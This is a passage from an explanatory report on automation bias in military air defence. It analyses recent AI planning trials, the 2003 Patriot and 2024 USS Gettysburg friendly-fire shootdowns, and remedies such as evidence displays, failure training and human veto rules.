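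The comparison is between the best of several tools, at 97%, and people in general, at 48%. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and set them problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Participants had to read about 20 pages of documents beforehand and often forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read it. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

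The Air Force also evaluated its own experiments. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators' performance and workload in the second sprint. Most of the results have come out in press releases and interviews.

None of these accounts gives the important number for automation bias, which is how often an operator accepted a plan that would not have worked. A tool that is right 97% of the time gives its user three bad plans in every hundred, and people are poor at noticing rare faults, particularly subtle ones. The tools can also produce more plans than a user is able to assess. In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one second on each solution would need more than 100 minutes to look through one company's output.

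In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for three successive steps: listing possible actions against a target, matching weapons to those actions and building a plan around the match. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said the team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed, but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Errors can accumulate across the steps. If each step were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 91% of finished plans would be error-free. If each step were right 90% of the time, that share would fall to about 73%.

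A later sprint, reported in September 2026, used scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed as events unfolded. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports the laboratory's lead researcher's conclusion that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures for speed or errors. Freed attention would help an air-defence crew if they used it to check doubtful tracks, though Skitka's students showed no such gain on their other task.

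These sprints concern what to do about a known target. The crew of a ship under attack must first decide whether a track is a threat at all, and may have only a few seconds to do so. Cutting the time needed to make a plan from 19 minutes to one is a large gain for a planning staff, but the crew has only about a minute to deal with eight missiles.

The participants came to trust the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the third sprint as a sceptic and ended it regarding the AI's output as a good starting point, although some of it was only an "80% solution", which implies that Nguyen was still checking it. Henley reports that trust rose steadily as operators gained experience, but does not say whether it rose more for the better tools. The Air Force seems to regard too little trust as a bigger obstacle than too much. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), making leaders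 and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

Misplaced trust in AI can do damage even without a saturation attack. Keating recounts a September 2026 CNN report that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship, with aircraft already in the air, because an analyst using AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

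## What has happened when crews relied on aids in combat?

In the Air Force's trials, a bad plan only wasted time. In combat, crews acting on wrong or missing labels have shot down their own side's aircraft, which the military calls fratricide. Public records are fairly full for two cases, the US Army's Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea in 2024. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, these crews were defending against real missile attacks, but none of them seems to have faced many incoming weapons at once when it fired.

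### The Tornado and the missile symbol

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew followed its rules for self-defence: it sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, as it began its descent, and killed both men aboard, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

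The software had classified the jet by its flight path and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The jet met these criteria as it descended towards its base. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

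Two separate faults contributed to the missing reply. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and the crew received no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded the codes. If the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, the codes would not have helped, but the board counted their absence as a contributory factor.

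The battery was also short of outside information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than 10 seconds, though this figure may cover only the last part of the sequence. The difference matters because the board concluded that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the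 Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting even 20 seconds to see what the track did would have been possible only if the crew had closer to a minute than to ten seconds.

In the second incident, a Patriot crew fired on a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, and killed a third airman. Much less information about this case is public. The Defense Science Board described a complex chain of failures in these incidents and said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It also counted a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system, an error that did not depend on Patriot's software.

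### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were fratricides. The same two errors look very different beside the number of friendly flights:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements that hit a friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Friendly sorties that a Patriot shot down | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
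| Errors per observation, if each of 60 Patriot units had seen every sortie once | 2 of 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Threatening ballistic missiles engaged | 9 of 9 | 100% |

All these figures are correct, or at least follow from the Defense Science Board's numbers. They differ because of the base rate, which was about 4,600 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile. For 99 shots in 100 to have been right, the batteries could have mistaken only about one friendly sortie in 450,000 for a missile. In an attack with as many missiles as friendly aircraft, hardly anyone would have noticed an error rate of one in 20,500.

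The Patriot system did badly among friendly aircraft in Iraq because it was set up for heavy missile attack. The units there had no assigned role against aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The operating rules made sense for that job but left very little room for error when thousands of friendly jets were flying overhead.

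Measured by sortie, Patriot and its crews told friend from enemy extremely well, partly because most sorties were easy cases and many never came near a battery. Catching at least 90% of the missiles with so few false alarms would take a d′ above 5, compared with 2 in the earlier worked examples. The risk was far higher for an aircraft that flew towards a battery on a missile-like path while its IFF set was not working, and nobody has published how many did.

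The 18% is also uncertain because it comes from only eleven engagements. Treated as a random sample, they are compatible with a long-run share of wrong shots anywhere between about 2% and 52%. The figure also combines two kinds of label. Nine of the ten tracks that US units engaged as ballistic missiles really were ballistic missiles, but the only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew told that "Patriot is usually right" would have learned nothing about the anti-radiation missile label, which was the one most likely to be wrong.

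### What the tests had shown and the crews had learned

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot's software could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later upgrades, and training and operating procedures did not address it. Those responsible for the system assumed that operators would make up for its errors, but nobody tested whether operators could.

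After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the culture among its crews stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, which crews could pass without having to doubt the system's label for a target. The Royal Air Force board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had covered generic threats and not how to identify false alarms. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the control stations.

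Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley concluded that the operators showed automation bias, but warned against blaming them too much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do.

The crew that shot down the Tornado is a doubtful case of automation bias, because they had very little evidence against the label. They did send an IFF query, but the software had already counted a missing reply towards the label, so a second missing reply added almost no information. The aircraft's change in flight path would have been useful evidence against the label, but it had not happened yet.

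The crew's trust in the system was reasonable given what their instructors had told them, but not given what the tests had shown. The overtrust seems to have been mainly the organisation's, since it had the test results and kept teaching crews as if it did not. A British minister said that no single cause was to blame for the Tornado's loss (Hansard, 2004).

### The Gettysburg's night

In December 2024, the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On 21 December, the Truman's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen belonging to the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Over the following hours, the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, an official told TWZ.

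At 11:25 p.m. GMT, already the 22nd in the Red Sea, the Gettysburg fired at an F/A-18F returning to land on the carrier. Both crew members ejected before the missile hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18. That missile passed about 100 feet from the jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire. The team in the combat information center believed the jets were cruise missiles.

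Several systems that should have identified the jets were working badly. Marine Corps Times, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the datalink through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the display could show old replies, leave out replies in one IFF mode, or fail to match IFF data with tracks from the ships' shared sensor network. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had a fault.

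The watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were on their way back. The new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). They saw the jets as "unknown" contacts.

The crew went from "unknown" to "cruise missile" because they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed and that the IFF and Link 16 were working. Investigators called this "expectation and false belief".

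Believing either that the IFF was working or that every jet had landed could have been enough to make the crew mistake a jet for a missile. Suppose that three jets are returning and one missile may be on its way. If the crew knows that the IFF is dead, an "unknown" label doesn't help them tell a jet from the missile, and any given track has a 75% chance of being a jet. If they wrongly think that the IFF identifies 95% of friendly jets, an unknown track seems 20 times as likely to be the missile as any one jet, which raises the apparent chance of a missile from 25% to 87%. If they think that every jet has landed, the missile is the only possibility left.

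The captain had some reason to suspect that the flying programme had changed. After the early Houthi response, the Navy reassigned more of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised him enough that he called his superiors. But the cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes, and investigators found that members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

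### Almost five minutes without an order

The strike group's lawyer gave its staff the first warning at 11:25, after noticing friendly symbols on a track that someone had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not order anyone to cancel an engagement or hold fire.

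A prompt order could hardly have saved the first jet. An order to stop the second shot would have had to come within about a minute. Investigators thought this was possible and that the admiral in charge of the group should have given the order, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). For the rest of the five minutes, only the restraint of the Gettysburg's crew protected the third jet. Even a timely order might not have worked, since TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

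The delay matters for any design that gives a person a veto. The staff had information on a screen and over the radio that contradicted the label, and someone noticed it almost immediately. Turning that person's doubt into an order took the longest.

### Which part was automation bias?

Investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not speaking up, and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

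The public summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes, none of them technological: too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who could have challenged the captain's mistake did not do so forcefully. The Aviationist goes further and writes that no mechanical failures contributed. That is hard to reconcile with its own account of the IFF and radar faults, or with the passage TWZ quotes from the report, which lists the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances.

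The failures were of several kinds:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent IFF faults | Equipment | Friendly jets appeared as "unknown" |
| The new watch did not know of the IFF fault | Communication | Operators read meaning into a missing reply |
| Link 16 outages | Equipment | Fewer shared positions to check against |
| Reduced radar coverage on the ship, faulty radar on the plane | Equipment and timing | Less data on the returning jets |
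| The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes | Planning | The watch did not know when jets would return |
| The cruiser spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group | Training | Ship and aircrews had little practice together |
| Nobody stopped the captain | Teamwork | His mistake went uncorrected |
| The crew assumed that IFF and Link 16 worked | Partly automation bias | "Unknown" came to mean "not friendly" |

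The last row counts as automation bias only for people who had reason to distrust the IFF. Several crew members told investigators that it failed often. Anyone who knew this and still took a missing reply as good evidence that a jet was not friendly relied on the system more than its record warranted. This does not apply to an operator who had just come on watch and had heard nothing about that night's fault. That operator needed a proper handover more than a warning about overtrust.

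The aid on the Gettysburg also contributed to the error differently from Patriot. Patriot's software displayed the wrong classification, "anti-radiation missile", and the crew acted on it. On the Gettysburg, according to the published accounts, people themselves changed "unknown" to "cruise missile", much as people on the Vincennes supplied the label "F-14". They read too much into the lack of an identification from the aid. Experiments on warning systems usually study the reverse error, in which people take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

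A warning not to trust the IFF would have helped the watch only if they had something better to consult. Their alternatives were Link 16, which was unreliable, radar, which was limited, and the plan for the jets' return, which they did not understand. Investigators nevertheless found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shots, and the Washington Times quotes the report on "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. But the Navy redacted much of the report, so outsiders cannot judge how visible those data points were to the captain at 11:25.

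More practice as a group might have mattered more than any single device. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group before it deployed, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut it to two days. One strike group official complained that the group never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the group had built up from poor equipment and limited practice.

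Business Insider reports that investigators noted possible crew fatigue, which may also have contributed, and some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended. A crew that is unsure whether the attack is over does not know which criterion to use for judging tracks. If it keeps the attack criterion after the missiles stop, many more harmless tracks will look like threats.

### Friendly losses in the Iran war

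The 2026 war between the United States and Iran produced more losses of this kind, but their causes are much less clear. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

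Later reports pointed to Kuwaiti fighter aircraft, although "air defences" might suggest a ground-based missile battery, such as Patriot in 2003. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites reports that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti jets because the investigation was still open. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still described the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

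On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman after Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", as Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The pilot was in good condition two days later. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and a full investigation is under way.

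None of these statements attributes either incident to automation. An inquiry could still find that an aid misled someone, since fighter pilots may also rely on sensors and identification systems, but it could equally find a broken radio, a bad briefing or a pilot who saw what he expected. In both incidents, as in 2003 and 2024, friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace as enemy missiles or drones, or shortly after them.

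### The cases nobody investigates

These incidents led to investigations because something had gone wrong. The many occasions when a crew relied on its aids and was right usually led to no comparable inquiry. The Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Marine Corps Times' description of a chart in the investigation. A Navy officer told reporters that more than 30 warships had taken part in sustained combat. The Gettysburg's group had stopped four weapons on the night of the shootdown.

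An investigator who studies only failures can easily mistake a common habit for a cause. Patriot crews trusted their software in both fratricides, but presumably also in the nine engagements of ballistic missiles, since those crews had the same kind of training. If 90% of all crews trusted their aids without checking, and this did not affect their risk of error, an investigator examining two fratricides would still find trusting crews in both cases 81% of the time.

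Of the figures missing from the Defense Science Board's public summary, the number of wrong labels that crews rejected matters most for assessing automation bias. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft that Patriot's software had wrongly labelled as missiles. If those were the only friendly aircraft it mislabelled during the whole war, crews caught none of its errors. If it mislabelled 200, crews rejected 99% of its errors and were excellent supervisors.

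Counting only destroyed aircraft also understates how often crews misjudge. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, Business Insider reports. Including the Gettysburg's two shots, warships fired on at least three friendly aircraft in that campaign and destroyed only one. A fourth aircraft, the third F/A-18, escaped because the Gettysburg did not fire.

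The same caution applies to the successes. Stopping every missile is weak evidence of good judgement, because a crew that fires at everything will also stop them. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements in 2003 successful and the ninth probably so, but it also noted that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike earlier ones, did not break up in flight. A faster or more confusing raid might have produced misses, and investigators would then have looked for crews who trusted their aids too little. The Navy concluded after the Stark that crews should stop waiting for the first shot, whereas the natural lesson after the Gettysburg is to wait. Each lesson is a response to the kind of error the Navy had just suffered, and we can't tell from either incident how many errors of the other kind its lesson might cause.

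Comparing crews whose ships had the same fault would reveal more. A Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting the Gettysburg's IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Other warships therefore probably fought in the Red Sea with much the same weakness but did not shoot down a friendly jet. Their crews may have had better handovers, known when their aircraft were due back, or just been lucky. Interviewing them could help to tell these explanations apart.

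Some of the evidence against Patriot comes from tests, so it was not selected because a failure had already occurred. Tests had exposed the system's misclassification before the deaths in Iraq. In a later operational test of upgraded software, Hawley found that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. Such tests also let evaluators count the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone, which wartime inquiries can rarely do.

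## What reduces these errors?

Most remedies take time, and a crew under saturation attack has very little. An officer needs seconds to read a list of contrary evidence or to hear a second opinion. Training and rules written in advance take no time during the attack, but they can fail if the attack differs from what planners expected.

### Displays that show the evidence

Researchers in the US Navy's TADMUS programme built a decision support system for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six parts:

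| Part of the display | What it showed | Error it was meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current speed, height, course and other data, clearly labelled | Misreading a value |
| Track history | A graph of the track's past movements, with weapon ranges | Forgetting whether an aircraft had climbed or descended |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest useful moment for each required action | Late or forgotten actions |
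| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions behind it | Explaining away contrary evidence |
| Comparison to normal values | How well the track fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Matching the track to the wrong pattern |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks and the next action for each | Overlooking a track |

The "basis for assessment" might show that an officer could call an aircraft a threat only by assuming it carried a weapon. The officer could then send a friendly aircraft to look. The designers did not filter out tracks, and officers could call up the raw data on each one. The 1996 design also put an arrow beside each altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which the Aegis displays lacked in 1988.

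*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping missions with the new screen beside its usual displays and two without it. In each mission, many tracks, some highly ambiguous, appeared in a short time.

With the new screen, the teams named more of the contacts that five outside experts considered critical. The gain appeared early and midway through the missions but not late, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. The teams also took more of the required defensive actions in time. They did not issue more radio warnings or illuminate more aircraft with radar than before.

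The improvement in defensive actions is encouraging because the Stark's officers put off precautions of this kind. But Morrison and colleagues measured how many critical contacts the teams named, not how many harmless ones they also named, so the screen could have improved discrimination or just lowered the criterion. The unchanged number of warnings counts somewhat against a lower criterion, although some of the experts doubted that warnings were a good measure in these missions. The trial also does not show whether the screen would have prevented a shot at a friendly aircraft.

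Teams with the screen talked less, mainly because they no longer had to ask one another for basic data. They also tended to query ambiguous orders, such as those with the wrong track number, more often. That difference was not statistically significant, but confused track numbers had caused serious mistakes in earlier TADMUS tests.

The researchers did not time how long officers took to read the screen or test its parts separately. Officers made the most use of the parts designed for a quick look. They rated the basis for assessment as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. If reading it takes five seconds, reading it for eight missiles would take 40 of the 61 seconds available, so a crew would have to reserve it for one or two doubtful tracks.

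In later interviews, officers judged the software's method of ranking threats too simple. Liebhaber and Feher recommended showing each threat rating graphically, with the word "high", "medium" or "low" and a history of how the rating had changed. The officers disliked numbers because they suggested a precision the ratings did not have. Three levels still give a crew more information than a bare label.

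### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Some identification aids for foot soldiers work much like IFF. A device on the rifle queries transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets, and if no reply comes, the aid reports "unknown".

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people use a simulated combat identification aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was, and this half adjusted their decision criterion more appropriately as the reliability changed.

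The watch on the Gettysburg needed the same kind of information about its IFF. In the earlier example of three returning jets and one possible missile, misplaced faith in the IFF made an unknown track appear 87% likely to be the missile. If the display showed that the IFF was identifying only half of the friendly jets that night, that probability would drop to 40%. Reading such a notice takes a second or two, once per watch rather than once per track. However, the notice can report only faults that the system detects, and the Gettysburg's IFF failed intermittently and in several ways. A crew could also estimate the failure rate from the replies of aircraft it had already identified by other means.

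Displaying the aid's confidence in each label has helped less than the mathematics of combining evidence would suggest. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which people did substantially better with an aid after instructions that explained simple features of its algorithm, but showing them a valid confidence rating on every trial did not help. As problems became harder, people followed the aid less, apparently because they noticed its growing error rate more than their own growing difficulty. An officer who makes this mistake will abandon the aid on the harder tracks, where unaided judgement is even worse.

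*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also found that a more transparent aid helped, but that giving users feedback on how well calibrated their trust was gave no further benefit. For air defence, this suggests that explaining the aid's weaknesses before a watch is likely to help more than adding another number to each track.

The effort needed to correct a suggestion also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working with an AI's suggested annotations were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. A console that accepts a label with one button but needs four steps to change it would presumably have the same effect. Designers could remove the extra steps without slowing the crew down.

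### Practising with an aid that fails

Warning people that an aid can fail seems to help much less than letting them see it fail. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and users could check the underlying readings themselves.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told all 24 engineering students that a diagnostic aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during practice. In the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the aid missed, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen it miss faults in practice. For the second missed fault, the rates were 22.2% and 18.2%. The students who had only been warned learned the same lesson from a single miss, but a warship might not survive the first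 threat its aid misses.

Practice with missed faults did not help students catch wrong diagnoses, which 74% of them followed, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had earlier found that trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but watched the system no more closely when the aid reported no fault. An air-defence crew would therefore need practice with both wrong and missing labels.

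*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger experiment with 88 students. Half of them saw the aid make one wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. When it made another at the end, two of these 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The students who saw the early failure also checked slightly more of the relevant readings, 97.4% against 92.0%, without taking significantly longer to decide. If this result carries over to military crews, letting them see the aid fail in training would protect them while adding almost no time to their decisions.

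However, the first failure came at most about two hours before the second. The students' trust partly recovered as the aid got its next diagnoses right, and a crew at sea may go months between failures. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five seemed not to have taken the readings in. A drill that only requires officers to look at the evidence would not have helped these students.

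The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in novices or experts. That is compatible with the Berlin results, in which practice made the errors rarer but did not eliminate them. Experience also seems to reduce the errors only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

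Practice with failures could also make crews trust the aid too little. A crew that came to believe its own judgement was more accurate than the aid would overrule it whenever the two disagreed, which quadrupled the errors in the earlier 100-track example. Exercises have to include far more failures than a normal watch, so instructors would need to tell crews how often the real aid fails and on what kinds of track.

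Some mistaken identifications come from false expectations rather than from a decision aid. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2009) argues that training should also counter such expectations under stress, such as the Gettysburg crew's belief that every jet had landed. It proposes a research agenda but reports no results.

### Repairs to Patriot and Aegis

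After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, commanders improvised an extra check before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes how this arrangement led to the next loss. Electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the battalion's tactical director, intending only to prepare, ordered the launchers to ready. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor shot down a Navy F/A-18.

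The second look was meant to give a person time to catch a false label. Under this procedure, however, an order to prepare acted as an order to fire, because the director did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot was defending. The batteries still needed the Air Force's permission to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

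The longer-term recommendations addressed roles and training. In 2004, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory advised the Army to redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not software, made the final firing decisions, and called for more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, and exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises".

The Army tried moving firing decisions from the two people in a Patriot van to a larger fire coordination centre, similar to an Aegis ship's combat information centre. More people could build a fuller picture of the airspace, but they would have only a few seconds to do it. While preparing for a test of this arrangement and of new software, the unit completed its training events but did not reach the required performance. Hawley reports that Army evaluators concluded the upgraded system required more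 of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

The most important change by 2017 was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews how to question the software's labels. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people out of the control stations before they became truly proficient. According to Hawley, incidents still occurred in tests of new software, most often when events departed from the script.

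The Navy responded to the Gettysburg shootdown with software repairs and training. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis, according to TWZ. Another said the Navy had begun 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships. Work on the IFF software was still under way across the fleet.

These measures address two of the causes that investigators found, faulty equipment and poor preparation. Working IFF takes none of the crew's time and removes a source of ambiguity before they have to identify an aircraft. But the officers described funding and programmes without giving results, so it is unclear whether crews now mistake fewer friendly aircraft. The next fault may also be a different one, but a thorough handover between watches would help with any fault the previous crew had noticed,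 and it takes only a few minutes before an attack.

### Rules and roles

A commander can set some rules for automatic fire before the first missile appears. In the earlier example of missiles from the west and airliners in the east, the commander could allow automatic fire against fast, low tracks in the west and require a person's approval in the east. The crew could then spend all its time on the airliners.

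Patriot's automatic mode had too few intermediate settings for this kind of arrangement. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", which gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A rule based on direction also fails if a friendly jet returns from the west. The crew has to know the flight plan, and someone has to change the rule when the plan changes.

Dividing the tracks among several people saves time, but coordination uses up some of the savings. One officer with 61 seconds can make four 15-second checks, so two officers can cover all eight missiles. If each check also takes five seconds of coordination, they can cover only six. The division of work can also fail, as when TADMUS teams sent messages that nobody acted on. Extra people may not catch the aid's mistakes, as with Skitka's pairs of students. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* notes that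 automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

Another option is to give one person the job of arguing against each shot. The combat cases suggest that doubt was often present but had little effect. An officer on the Vincennes said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the strike group's lawyer quickly noticed friendly symbols on what the Gettysburg's crew took for a missile. To do better, a designated dissenter would need different evidence, such as the flight plan and the raw radar data, and the authority to stop a shot without first persuading the captain.

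The value of a dissenter depends on how many of the intended shots are wrong. Suppose a dissenter stops half of the wrong shots and delays 5% of the correct ones. If 18 of every 100 intended shots are at friendly aircraft, as in Patriot's 2003 engagements, the dissenter saves nine aircraft and delays about four correct shots. If one in 100 is wrong, the dissenter has an even chance of saving one aircraft and delays about five correct shots. The role therefore seems most useful when attacks are sparse and friendly aircraft are numerous. The dissenter's rates here are illustrative, and a real dissenter might do worse after objecting wrongly a few times.

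Crews also need a procedure for returning to closer human control, and to a stricter criterion for firing, when an attack ends. The commander could set automatic fire to expire after a fixed period unless someone renews it. This would not hinder the defense while missiles are arriving, but a second wave might come just after automatic fire lapses. Under any rule, the display should show the current mode prominently, because the Patriot director's mistake was partly about which mode the system was in.

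### When a veto is real

Accounts differ on whether the crew had about a minute or less than ten seconds, and whether a veto could have saved the Tornado depends largely on which is correct. If an officer needs eight seconds to check a track and two to stop the shot, ten seconds is enough for one veto. If two tracks arrive at once, the software will fire at one of them unchecked. With 61 seconds, the officer could check six tracks, provided they were already paying attention when the first appeared.

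Operators' attention is hard to guarantee. Hawley points out that people are poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in quickly, because they first have to work out what is happening. For about 20 years, US air-defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He writes that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

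Requiring a person to approve each shot avoids this problem but creates another, since the weapon stays silent when the person runs out of time. Take eight tracks that the software has labelled hostile, and an officer with time to check only four of them, chosen at random. If the checks are always right, the average results are as follows:

| The eight tracks | A person must approve each shot | Software fires unless a person vetoes |
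|---|---|---|
| 7 missiles, 1 friendly jet | 3.5 missiles not engaged | 0.5 friendly jets fired on |
| 1 missile, 7 friendly jets | 0.5 missiles not engaged | 3.5 friendly jets fired on |

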